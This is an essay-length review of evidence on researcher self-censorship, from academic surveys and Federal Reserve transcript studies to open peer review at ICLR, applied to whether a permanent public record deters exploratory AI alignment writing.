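A pseudonym protects the author's name but doesn't make a dangerous idea safer to publish. Sharing the idea with a small private circle addresses both problems if nobody leaks it. This doesn't give a busy person more time, although a message to friends takes less time than a post. The most useful question is whether researchers would publish a post that later vanished, because it separates fear of later use from fear of immediate criticism. Other people could copy a real post before it vanished, so this works better as a survey question than as a forum feature.

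The answers will be less clear when someone has several reasons. For example, Hepburn might still be upset by votes on an anonymous post. MathiasKB's Signal groups and shared documents fit almost any row of the table, because senior researchers who use them might be avoiding journalists, keeping dangerous ideas private, or skipping the work of polishing a public post.

People's past choices can also rule out some causes. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement called Pacing the Frontier. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that month in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, about 24%, were anonymous. Adding a name takes no time and reveals no dangerous idea, so neither lack of time nor an information hazard can explain why they withheld theirs. They might have worried about their employer, their colleagues, strangers online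 or how someone could use the list in ten years. Some may just value their privacy.

The 24% shows that when anonymity is easy, a substantial minority of people at these companies will use it to express an opinion on AI. It is not an estimate of how many alignment researchers censor themselves, because many signatories probably don't work on alignment, signing a shared statement is different from publishing a speculative idea, and the list leaves out anyone who was too worried to sign at all.

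A survey based on the table could estimate the missing number. As an invented example, suppose a group of alignment researchers published 190 ideas last year and can remember another 100 that they kept private. They say they would have published 25 of the 100 under an untraceable pseudonym, but only 10 in a post that vanished after a month. The best estimate of *D*, the number of ideas held back by fear of later use, would then be 10, and the share deterred would be 10 / (190 + 10), or 5%. The other 15 ideas would mostly reflect a fear of what people would say straight away. A survey that asked only whether people "worry about their reputation" would have counted all 25. Real answers to hypothetical questions would be unreliable, since it is easy to claim that one would have published.

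## How much do people in other fields censor themselves?

In recent US surveys of university staff in other fields, between a fifth and a half of respondents said they had avoided a topic or softened something they wrote. Researchers who have looked at what people actually write, read or say when the risk changes also find self-censorship, though usually on a smaller scale. Nearly all of this work is about politically sensitive subjects.

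### What academics say about themselves

*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey from late 2021. The researchers invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 leading US universities, and 470 (about 10%) answered at least some of the questions. To choose the topics, the researchers interviewed 41 scholars about which conclusions were taboo, then picked ten, mostly about sex, race or politics. They asked the professors to imagine each one coming up at a conference or in another professional setting, and to answer "how reluctant would you feel about sharing your beliefs on this topic openly?" on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely).

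Professors' average reluctance to share their views ranged from 26, for the claim that demographic diversity often makes workplaces perform worse, to 50, for the claim that sexual coercion evolved because it benefited some men. Many professors reported no reluctance, and others reported the maximum. For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who thought the conclusion was true were more reluctant. Someone listening to conference discussions would therefore underestimate how many psychologists believe these conclusions, which fits Loury's warning that apparent consensus can mislead.

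The professors also rated how much risk they would face if they shared their views. The average was 64 out of 100 for attacks on social media, 55 for ostracism by some peers and 18 for being fired. But when Clark and colleagues asked the professors how far they would support punishing a scholar who gave genetic or evolutionary explanations for race or sex differences, the averages were only 15 for ostracism and 6 for firing. Fetterman and Sassenberg found a similar gap, though in both studies people may have described themselves as more tolerant than they are. The fear could also be reasonable if a small minority does most of the attacking.

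*Silence in the Classroom* (Honeycutt, 2024) reports the largest survey, run by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech. In spring 2024, FIRE emailed 112,510 academics in all fields at 55 US universities, and 6,269 (5.6%) took part. Asked whether they had "toned down anything you have written lately" because they worried it might cause too much controversy, about 35% said yes. In the 1950s, at the end of the McCarthy era, 9% of social scientists said yes to the same question, but the two groups are not closely comparable.

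For other questions, FIRE defined self-censorship as not sharing certain views for fear of social, professional, legal or violent consequences. Answers varied a lot by setting.

| Setting | Not at all likely to self-censor | Likely, very likely or extremely likely |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of research topics | 61% | 20% |
| Academic publications | 50% | 27% |
| Publications and talks for a general audience | 28% | 40% |
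| Email, social media and other online settings | 16% | 56% |

The remaining respondents chose "somewhat likely". Alignment forums are more like the settings in the last two rows than like an academic journal. However, the last row also includes private email, and many of these academics may have been thinking of political arguments on social media.

About 40% of FIRE's respondents were somewhat or very worried about damaging their reputation because someone misunderstood something they had said or done. This question is closer than most survey questions to the fear of having something used against you later, although it covers recent words and actions as well as old ones. Under 2% had ever been disciplined for their research, and another 3% had been threatened with discipline. The fear may still be justified, because people who keep quiet give nobody a reason to punish them.

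The surveys disagree about whether job security reduces self-censorship. Clark and colleagues found that tenured and untenured professors censored themselves almost equally (40.0 against 40.6). They suggest that tenure offers no protection from ostracism or attacks on social media. Honeycutt's survey for FIRE found that academics without tenure were more likely to censor themselves in every professional setting. This survey had a much larger sample and included more kinds of temporary staff, so it was more likely to detect a difference. Its result also fits Tripodi and colleagues' finding that academics take more risks after tenure.

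In a newer survey, Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, one in five respondents agreed that in the past five years they had avoided pursuing certain research topics because of changes in state law or policy. The figure was 29% in states with laws restricting how universities handle subjects such as race and gender. The survey was emailed to 225,663 addresses at US universities and colleges between September and November 2025. The response rate was just under 3%, and the analysis used 4,003 responses.

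The odds that a mathematician had avoided a topic were about a third of the odds for a social scientist, presumably because few mathematical topics are politically sensitive. Computer scientists' answers did not differ significantly from social scientists'. Ithaka S+R does not explain why, and the estimate for computer scientists is imprecise, but technical work is evidently not always free of pressure to avoid topics.

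### Why the percentages are unreliable

FIRE's 35% comes from the 5,014 people who answered that question, fewer than one in twenty of those invited, and people who feel silenced have more reason to answer a survey about it. If people who had toned something down were twice as likely to answer as people who hadn't, the true share among everyone invited would be about 21%.

The survey could also have understated self-censorship. One professor told FIRE that it had taken two weeks to find the courage to fill it in, and others may have been too afraid to answer at all. If people who had toned something down were half as likely to answer as those who hadn't, the true share would be about 52%. Clark and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. Their sample closely resembled the wider population in age, gender, academic position and politics, but it could still have contained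 too many or too few frightened people.

Such low response rates are normal. The early 2024 survey behind Ithaka S+R's *Perceptions of Academic Freedom in Teaching* had a response rate of 3.9%. How organisers present a survey can add to the problem. According to the University of Michigan Faculty Senate (2026), at least half of respondents to a February 2025 survey at the university were avoiding certain topics or conversations in their teaching. A working group then sent a second survey to learn more about people's experiences of censorship, and someone with no such experience could easily ignore it.

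The survey questions are also worded in ways that group different kinds of restraint together. A scientist who deletes an insult from a book review and one who deletes an unwelcome result from a paper have both toned something down to avoid controversy, but only the second has withheld something readers needed. FIRE's definition excludes ordinary politeness from its other questions, provided that respondents remember it while answering. The psychology survey's question about reluctance doesn't specify a reason, so it also counts professors who would rather not discuss a subject they know little about. In Ithaka S+R's survey, some people may have avoided a topic because they thought the law required it, which is compliance rather than a chilling effect.

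A "yes" also reveals nothing about how much was lost. Someone who softened one sentence counts the same as someone who abandoned a book.

### Economists and the flagged words

In January 2025, the US government began screening federal research grants under new executive orders. The press soon reported that agencies were flagging words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis" in grant applications and other documents. Researchers did not automatically lose grants for using these words, and the screening did not cover the working papers that economists post before peer review. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examined whether economists avoided the words in those papers anyway.

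They collected 28,081 working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026, and searched the abstracts for 197 flagged terms. Some of these terms have other meanings in economics, where "equity" can mean shares in a company and "race" can mean a contest, so they had a language model judge from the surrounding text whether each flagged word was about gender, race, the environment or something else. As a check, they compared its labels with the subject codes that authors choose for their papers. Of the papers it labelled as about gender, 35% had the code for the economics of gender, compared with 0.3% of other papers. The main outcome was whether an abstract used at least one flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment, which about 11% did.

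Rohner and colleagues then divided US universities at the median by the share of their research spending that came from the federal government. The more dependent universities had more to lose. A paper belonged to this group if at least half of its authors worked at such universities. The estimated effect is

(*H*₂ − *H*₁) − (*L*₂ − *L*₁)

where *H* is the share of papers using flagged words at the more dependent universities, *L* is the share at the less dependent ones, 1 means before 2025 and 2 means from 2025 onwards. Anything that changed both groups equally, such as a general loss of interest in a subject, cancels out. The two groups had followed similar paths before 2025. Afterwards, the share fell at the more dependent universities and, if anything, rose at the others.

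| Comparison | Change, in percentage points | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| More against less dependent US universities | −2.7 | 2.5% |
| More dependent US universities against UK universities | −3.0 | 6.8% |
| Same author over time, classified by their university before 2025 | −1.2 | 22% |
| Same author over time, classified by each paper's team | −2.7 | 4.7% |

A second method of averaging the years gave a fall of 2.5 percentage points. If the more dependent universities had used flagged words about as often as the whole sample did, this would mean that roughly a quarter of their papers with flagged words disappeared or lost those words. This is substantial for a policy that did not formally apply to them, but it involves only two or three papers in every hundred.

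The results for individual authors are less convincing. When Rohner and colleagues classified authors by where they worked before the policy, the fall was less than half as large and could easily be due to chance. In the larger estimate, based on teams, the same author used fewer flagged words when working with a team mostly from dependent universities. But authors choose their co-authors, so this is weaker evidence that the policy changed how each person wrote.

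The fall remained when Rohner and colleagues left out papers that acknowledged money from any federal agency, which made up only about 18% of the US papers. They interpret this as a sign of self-censorship. Authors without a grant may still have hoped to win one later, or worried about drawing attention to a university that relied on federal money.

University managers may also have pressed staff to be careful. Many universities closed diversity offices or removed related language from their websites. Allowing for these steps did not change the estimate, but nearly all authors at the more dependent universities had an employer that had taken them, so it is hard to separate the authors' own caution from their employers'. Private advice from a dean would not appear in the data.

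Some authors may have kept their topic and changed only their vocabulary, for example from "climate crisis" to "rising temperatures", and readers lose much less from that than from nobody doing the study. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, and the rest from papers that mentioned these subjects in passing, although neither half was statistically clear by itself. In environmental research, the more dependent universities used fewer flagged words but did not clearly publish fewer papers on the topic.

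Senior and junior economists seem to have reacted about equally. The study shows that economists with more exposure held back relative to others, but the total number of papers using the flagged words in these contexts was still higher in 2025, at more than 500, than in 2020–2023. The study cannot show how much economists were already censoring themselves before 2025, or in which political direction.

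### Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures

The best-known study of self-censorship under a vaguer threat is about readers. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, examined monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Penney picked the subjects from a list of keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

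Views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell by about 20% to 30% after the disclosures, depending on the method, and a rising trend became a falling one. Penney found no similar fall in the other groups of articles he used for comparison. Reading the terrorism articles was legal and nobody had threatened their readers, so this looks like a fairly pure chilling effect.

The method does not rule out other explanations. Interest in terrorism follows the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing happened two months before the disclosures, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. Traffic to the article on Hamas rose so sharply during fighting in Gaza in 2012 that Penney removed it from part of the analysis. The traffic counts available at the time also left out Wikipedia's mobile site, which more and more people were using. The comparison articles partly control for this, since their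 readers were moving to phones too.

A deeper difficulty with Penney's study is that everyone could read the news about surveillance. Rohner and colleagues could compare economists who had more to lose with economists who had less, but Penney had only totals for each article, so he could not separate frightened readers from others. His result makes it plausible that a vague threat can change behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how large the change is.

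### What listeners lose when students speak in public

Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly assigning some people to face an audience. Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, surveyed students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in November 2019. He promised half of them complete anonymity. He told the others that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and mentioned that the laboratory's system already had their names, hinting that these might be attached. He removed all names before sharing anything.

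The students then rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 10. Ten concerned sensitive subjects, including Confederate statues, trigger warnings and reparations for slavery. Students in an earlier survey had told Braghieri which side of each issue was more acceptable on campus. Answers in the public group were 0.24 standard deviations closer to that side, a fairly small shift. Students who called themselves moderate or conservative shifted more than liberals did, so the campus appeared more united in public than it was in private.

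Such a shift doesn't necessarily deprive listeners of information. If everyone added one point to their true answer, a listener who knew this could subtract it. But if some people care more about their image than others, the listener can't tell whether a public answer of 7 is one student's honest 7 or another's inflated 5.

A small shift in what people say can remove a lot of information about what they think. Suppose half of all students support a policy and half oppose it, and everyone tells the truth in private, but a fifth of the opponents claim in public to support it. Only one student in ten has misreported, and measured support rises from 50% to 60%, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. In information theory, the information in a statement is the amount by which it reduces a listener's uncertainty, in this case about what the speaker really thinks. By that measure, the average falls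 from one bit per student in private to about 0.61 bits in public, a loss of 39%.

Braghieri could not see students' true opinions, so he tested how well their answers predicted their political ideology, how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a women's organisation, and whether they later signed an anonymous petition for yearly sexual harassment training. Public answers carried 25% to 50% less information about these than private answers did. The version of the study published in 2024 also covered the university's San Diego campus and put the loss at 30% to 50%, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's current university.

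Those figures are for an ideal listener who knows exactly how people distort their answers, and real listeners did worse. Braghieri showed other students the public answers and paid them for accurate guesses about the private ones. They guessed the averages fairly well, but most did not realise that political ideology explained whose answers had shifted. They also took public agreement with a statement as a much stronger sign of a student's politics than it was. In the later version, according to Orlando, students tended to take public statements at face value unless the researchers drew attention to the effects of social image.

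The students had to give a number for every statement, so the experiment is about people distorting what they say rather than staying silent, as are the models of Morris and of Ottaviani and Sørensen.

### Which findings should hold for unfinished technical ideas?

FIRE's 35% and the quarter implied by the study of economists should not be used as estimates for alignment. A professor who doubts a popular view about race usually knows which opinion is risky, who will object and roughly what they will say. Someone with a half-worked-out method for overseeing AI systems knows none of this. The threat is that some unknown person may find one of their sentences useful, and they can't predict which sentence or when.

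The direction of Braghieri's result should hold wherever alignment researchers know which answer their audience prefers. They might know this for questions such as whether a laboratory's favourite safety technique works, or whether people should ever hand decisions to AI. His finding that small distortions can deprive listeners of a lot of information should also hold there, since it depends on differences between speakers and not on the subject. His results should matter less for a new technical proposal that has no socially acceptable side. Someone making such a proposal is more likely to fear looking incompetent, which these studies hardly examine.

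Caution will probably also spread beyond the people a threat formally covers, as it seems to have done among economists. If a large funder of alignment research became known for disliking a certain kind of argument, researchers without its grants might avoid the argument too. But the economists had a list of words and could easily remove one, while authors who don't know which sentence will cause trouble can't protect themselves as easily. Fewer of these authors than economists might react at all, because the danger is easy to forget, but those who do may be more likely to drop the whole idea. None of these studies tests that guess.

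These studies provide the least evidence about how a permanent record affects self-censorship. The psychologists imagined a conversation at a conference, the economists faced decisions about current funding, and Braghieri's students expected their classmates to see their answers in the next phase of the study. Most of these people would have had the same reasons for caution if all records were deleted after a few months. Better evidence comes from groups whose discussions moved onto a lasting record, such as officials at the US Federal Reserve, and from machine-learning researchers' views on public peer review.

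Since the backlash of September 2026, alignment researchers who estimate the chance of human extinction or criticise particular AI companies have faced a risk closer to the one the psychologists described. A post about how to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful probably does not carry the same risk, unless it also includes a forecast.

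## What changes when exploratory discussion goes on a permanent record?

The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. For years, its members believed their discussions were private, but then they learned that the public would be able to read them.

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has 19 members: seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes how these discussions became public. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but kept typed transcripts that almost no member knew about.

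In 1993 Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. Chairman Alan Greenspan warned the House Banking Committee that meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) could not work well if members feared that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon become public. Most members learned that October that typed transcripts of past meetings existed. The Fed quickly agreed to publish them five years after each meeting. Members could expect the same for future meetings, and the FOMC made this formal in February 1995.

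Greenspan's worry is close to that of a researcher with an unfinished alignment idea. The five-year delay also helps separate fear of later use from fear of an immediate reaction, which most surveys of self-censorship don't do. Colleagues in the room heard every remark immediately both before and after 1993, so members had no new reason to fear their criticism. The new risk was that outsiders would read the remarks years later, so a change in how members spoke is evidence about fear of later use.

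### Less disagreement in the room

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use the events of 1993 in this way. They found that members became less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan. An earlier version, Meade and Stasavage (2004), reported this for both the interest rate and the committee's stated leaning about future changes.

In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) counted the disagreements among voting members. The data, taken from the transcripts of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, showed whether each member supported the rate Greenspan proposed. They left out 1993 because it is hard to tell what members knew that year.

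| Voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreed aloud | 48 | 27 |
| of whom governors | 17 | 5 |
| of whom regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Voted against the proposal | 35 | 13 |

The share of opinions that disagreed with Greenspan fell from about 15% to 8%. Meade's *The FOMC* (2005) gives much higher rates, but she later corrected them, and the figures here are in line with her corrected ones.

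Publication may not have caused all of this. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, point out that disagreement was already uncommon, that new members were more moderate, and that Greenspan himself may have sought more agreement. Swank and colleagues considered whether the decisions had become easier, but concluded that they had probably become harder. For example, the committee changed the interest rate ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

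A newer study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), covers a much longer period, with 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It counts members as disagreeing if they wanted a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's. After 1993, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among regional presidents. The difference between the two groups is the firmer result, since changes in the economy affected both.

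Swank and colleagues offer an explanation for why governors changed more. In their model, experts who want to look competent prefer to hide their disagreements from the public, because competent people should reach the same answer. If the public can read a meeting's transcript, the experts settle their differences beforehand, off the record. The governors could easily do this because they worked in the same buildings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that the governors had "a serious exchange of ideas" the day before the committee met, without the regional presidents.

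Meyer joined after the change, so his account cannot show that such conversations were rarer before 1993. But Greenspan had predicted them, and they resemble the Signal groups and shared documents where, according to one EA Forum user, senior people now have their best discussions. If debate moves into private groups like these, participants may lose very little, but outsiders cannot hear or correct the doubts raised there, and later readers may mistake the transcript for the whole debate.

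### Conformity and better preparation

A public record might change more than disagreement. Hansen and colleagues expected that members might conform, meaning they would avoid standing out, but might also prepare better, because a future reader could see who had done the work. Economists call this second effect discipline.

Hansen and colleagues split each meeting into its two main parts to tell the effects apart. In the first, members gave views on the economy after weeks of preparation. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others gave less scripted responses. A computer program sorted the vocabulary into 40 topics by finding words that tended to occur together, and estimated how much of each member's speech was about each topic.

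In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The meetings had become more like a series of speeches. These averages could be misleading, however, because the economy was also changing and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short remarks.

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones. Outsiders know less about newcomers, so newcomers have more to gain or lose from what the transcript reveals. For each measure, the researchers estimated *φ*, the change after October 1993 in the effect of one extra year of Fed experience. The change for a newcomer relative to a colleague with 20 more years of experience is −20*φ*. For the count of numbers a member mentioned in the first part of the meeting, *φ* was about −0.21, so a newcomer's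 count rose by about 4.2 per meeting relative to that colleague's. The average count before October 1993 was just over eight.

| Change for newcomers relative to veterans | Prepared discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear difference | −52% |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | −1% to −7% | up to +6%, clear on one of three measures |
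| Predicted chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers brought more data and raised topics that their colleagues had not, which suggests better preparation. Once the chairman had stated his position, they made fewer but longer statements, asked far fewer questions and kept to a narrower range of topics, which suggests conformity. Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found almost no differences, so the gap between newcomers and veterans was probably not already growing before the actual change.

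The evidence that newcomers agreed more with Greenspan is weaker than the evidence that they spoke less often. The program predicted agreement from the topics each member raised. When Hansen and colleagues instead used the hand-coded record of who disagreed, the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer statistically clear.

To find out whether better preparation or conformity had the larger effect, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence. A member scored highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, later spent their time on the same topics. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity, and probably more.

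This conclusion is plausible but uncertain. A newcomer who stuck to subjects that everyone was bound to discuss at the next meeting would also score well, so some of the apparent influence could be conformity. This objection is weaker within a single meeting, where newcomers' early remarks also became better predictors of the later discussion even though they had become less like their colleagues' remarks. Hansen and colleagues do not claim that monetary policy improved.

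Iaryczower and colleagues used a model of the committee to estimate how often each member recommended the right policy, given the state of the economy. They estimate that publicity made correct recommendations more likely overall, although it helped in recessions and hurt in booms. In the model, members who want to look competent and unbiased hold back their own leanings towards high or low rates, and this benefit outweighs the harm from other distortions. If that is right, losing some of the disagreement did little harm. The estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions, including those about how outsiders judge members.

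Gardner and Woolley measured reasoning by counting sentences with words and phrases typical of argument in every Federal Reserve transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share of such sentences was 14.3% before the decision to release transcripts and 18.6% after it, but the rise had begun when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After they controlled for the chairman and economic conditions, the release of transcripts had no significant effect.

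This is reassuring about the amount of argument, but less so about the loss Greenspan feared. A "because" in a prepared speech counts the same as one in an improvised reply, and a member who drops a tentative idea may fill the time with well-argued remarks on a safer one. None of these studies can count the ideas members thought of but never mentioned.

### Judging the result or judging the recommendation

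Andrea Prat, one of the three economists who carried out the text analysis, had earlier studied what the public should be able to see. In his 2005 model, as Swank and colleagues summarise it, someone who employs an expert always benefits from seeing the consequences of the expert's actions, but may be worse off for seeing the actions themselves. This is because an expert who knows that others are watching may ignore private information and do what people expect an able expert to do.

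Suppose, as a simplified example, that a funder must choose between research plans A and B, and everyone thinks A has a 70% chance of being better. Half of all advisers are able and always identify the better plan. The other half are equally likely to pick either plan, regardless of which is better. Advisers don't know which kind they are. If all advisers are honest, the able ones recommend A 70% of the time and the others 50% of the time. A funder who sees only the recommendation should therefore put the chance that an adviser is able at 58% if they recommend A, but only 38% if they recommend B.

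An adviser whose evidence favours B should think B is 56% likely to be better. But recommending it would damage the adviser's reputation, so an adviser who cares enough about reputation will recommend A. If the funder waited and judged only by whether the advice turned out to be right, the funder would put the chance that an adviser is able at 67% if the advice was right and at zero if it was wrong. The adviser would then want to be right, and would recommend B.

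At first, readers of a forum post can see what it recommends but not whether it is right, and for claims about very advanced AI, the result may come too late to save the author's reputation. Prat's argument therefore suggests that a permanent record does more good where claims can soon be checked. The record is less of a worry for an author whose post contains a proof or an experiment, because readers can evaluate that directly.

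### When having to answer for a view improves thinking

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's statements to people who can check them. In a 1999 review of the experiments on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it improves thinking only under certain conditions.

Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger published one of the clearest experiments in 1989. Participants wrote their thoughts on controversial issues, some before stating a position and others after. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them to a person who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views.

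People who had not yet taken a position and did not know the other person's views thought in a more balanced way and considered more objections. Uncommitted people who knew those views tended to move towards them, which saved them the effort of thinking. People already committed to a position mostly produced arguments for it.

Lerner and Tetlock add that the audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how someone reached a conclusion than in how it turned out. The last condition seems to contradict Prat, who thinks it safer to judge experts by results. The two are compatible because Prat's audience compares the expert's choice with what an able person would probably choose, without examining the expert's reasons. Readers who only check whether a conclusion sounds sensible give its author a motive to sound sensible rather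 than to reason well, which they could encourage by following the argument step by step.

These experiments lasted minutes, and the participants had little at stake. They are good evidence that timing and audience matter, but they can't show how people think when someone may ask them to justify their views ten years later.

### Machine-learning researchers and open peer review

Many alignment researchers also submit papers to machine-learning conferences, some of which publish much of their peer review. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) describes an anonymous survey about this practice, conducted in August and September 2025. The organisers of ICLR sent the survey to people who had taken part in the conference that year, and 2,385 completed it. About 40% were PhD students and a quarter were professors.

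ICLR publishes every submission and its reviews, and keeps rejected papers online. NeurIPS, another leading conference, publishes reviews of accepted papers but releases rejected papers only if their authors agree. Both conferences keep reviewers anonymous to the public.

Most respondents (89%) favoured publishing at least some reviews, and three quarters had found public reviews or comments useful when reading other people's papers. But only 27% wanted conferences to release all rejected manuscripts. Researchers seem much less happy to have a permanent record of unsuccessful work than of successful work.

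Respondents' main worry was resubmission bias. Authors usually revise a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere, where reviewers who find the earlier rejection may mark it down. About 41% ranked this as the most important effect of full openness, ahead of fairer decisions and better reviews. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research that supports the worry, in which reviewers who knew of a previous rejection gave lower ratings on average.

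Twenty-eight percent of authors said they sometimes avoided submitting to fully open conferences. Of the 411 people who explained why, 235 mentioned resubmission bias. The next most common reason was that negative comments stay attached to a paper even if they are untrue or the author has since fixed the problem. Others held back papers that felt incomplete, or feared that a rejected manuscript under their name would harm their reputation early in their career. These last reasons closely resemble the fear of later use.

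The 28% figure could be too low for the field as a whole, because the survey went to people involved with a fully open conference and would have missed many who always avoid such conferences. Most of the deterred authors could send the same paper to a less open conference rather than abandon it, so the record affected where they submitted more than whether anyone read their work. Deterrence can also be useful. When Rao and colleagues asked about very poor submissions, including those generated by AI, 45% of respondents preferred to deter them even if that also deterred some legitimate papers, and 38% preferred the reverse.

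A third of reviewers feared that someone could identify them from a published review. Four in five said they were equally critical at open and closed conferences, while 12% were more critical at open ones and 6% were less critical. Among reviewers who strongly feared being identified, however, 26% had become less critical and 17% more so. The effect can therefore be small on average but larger among the people who worry most.

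About half of respondents agreed that they had more incentive to write a good review if it might become public. Rao and colleagues also used AI to compare reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The ICLR reviews were about 6.5% more correct and 2.2% more complete. This is weak evidence that openness improved the reviews, because the conferences differ in other ways.

### Which of these conditions hold for a forum post?

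Authors can prepare a full post, as Fed members prepared their views on the economy. If they expect that critics may read it for years, they could be more likely to look up the data, consider objections and drop careless claims. Comments and quick takes are more like the Fed's policy discussion, in which newcomers asked far fewer questions. If junior alignment researchers react the same way, readers will mostly lose naive questions and half-formed objections, which nobody would think to count as missing ideas.

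The main difference is that Fed committee members had to attend and give an opinion, while nobody has to post on a forum. Publicity made Fed members spend longer on remarks they would have made anyway, but a volunteer can avoid the extra work by not posting. This may be what happened with the EA Forum user who felt the need to do ten times the work on a short draft and left several drafts unfinished. A permanent record is therefore likely to be worse for discussion among volunteers than the Fed studies suggest.

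Authors on a forum also have several audiences. They often know what their peers think of a popular research programme, and the experiments suggest that this encourages them to agree with it. They don't know the views of someone who will read the post in ten years, which ought to encourage more careful thought. But a stranger searching for an embarrassing sentence is neither well informed nor interested in accuracy, and so doesn't meet Lerner and Tetlock's other conditions. Expecting such a reader may only make authors write more defensively, without the harder thinking that a knowledgeable critic might prompt.

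An author who publishes a first guess takes a position before doing most of the thinking, and may then spend the discussion defending it. Arguing the idea through with colleagues first avoids this, but readers then see only the finished argument, as readers of the Fed's transcripts may have done.

Finally, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have been public from the start, so they never went through a change like the Fed's in October 1993. People who strongly dislike being on the record may never have joined, and those who post regularly have presumably gotten used to it. So the most active authors are probably less sensitive to a permanent record than the Fed's members were.

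## What does the archive of early alignment writing let readers check?

Anyone can use the public archive to look up how a researcher's checkable claims turned out, or to compare what an AI company says now with what it said before. When readers can't yet check a claim about superhuman AI, they have to decide partly whom to believe, and an author's track record is one of the few things that can help.

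### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky alarmed many readers with a LessWrong post saying that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and that people could only hope to die with dignity. Two months later, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel took the risk seriously but put it at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage for this century.

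Yudkowsky was about twenty when, in an essay last updated in 1999, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The later examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team with little computing power building an AI that improves itself and very quickly transforms the world economy. Garfinkel thought the huge amounts of computing power and data behind recent AI progress counted against this. He also thought Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to justify his estimate at the time of a roughly 50% chance of doom.

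Garfinkel admitted that it might be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at twenty. He did so because the old belief closely resembled the new one: both held that an emerging technology was likely to kill everyone soon. Yudkowsky had also thought hard about nanotechnology, it was unclear when he had changed his mind, and Garfinkel didn't consider twenty especially young. Garfinkel later added that Yudkowsky had founded an organisation to deal with the danger, so the belief was very different from something in a bad school essay.

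Garfinkel said his examples were cherry-picked and that a complete review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He had not read all the old texts in full, and Yudkowsky hadn't had time to check the post. Garfinkel thought there was about a 50% chance that he would eventually want to correct something. He normally disapproved of cherry-picking, but hoped it was fair in this case because readers already respected Yudkowsky so highly and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes.

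### The replies

One commenter thought quoting the 1999 essay was about as sensible as digging up someone's school essays. The commenter had believed at school that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Critics could quote Yudkowsky's early opinions only because he had been virtuous enough to write them down. He had also disowned them, and his website told visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name.

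Another user replied that disowning a bad prediction doesn't remove it from a track record. This is true, but how a forecaster responds to a mistake is also evidence, and readers should trust forecasters more if they have visibly learned from their mistakes. Garfinkel had looked for a post in which Yudkowsky explained what the nanotechnology forecast taught him about forecasting AI, and hadn't found one.

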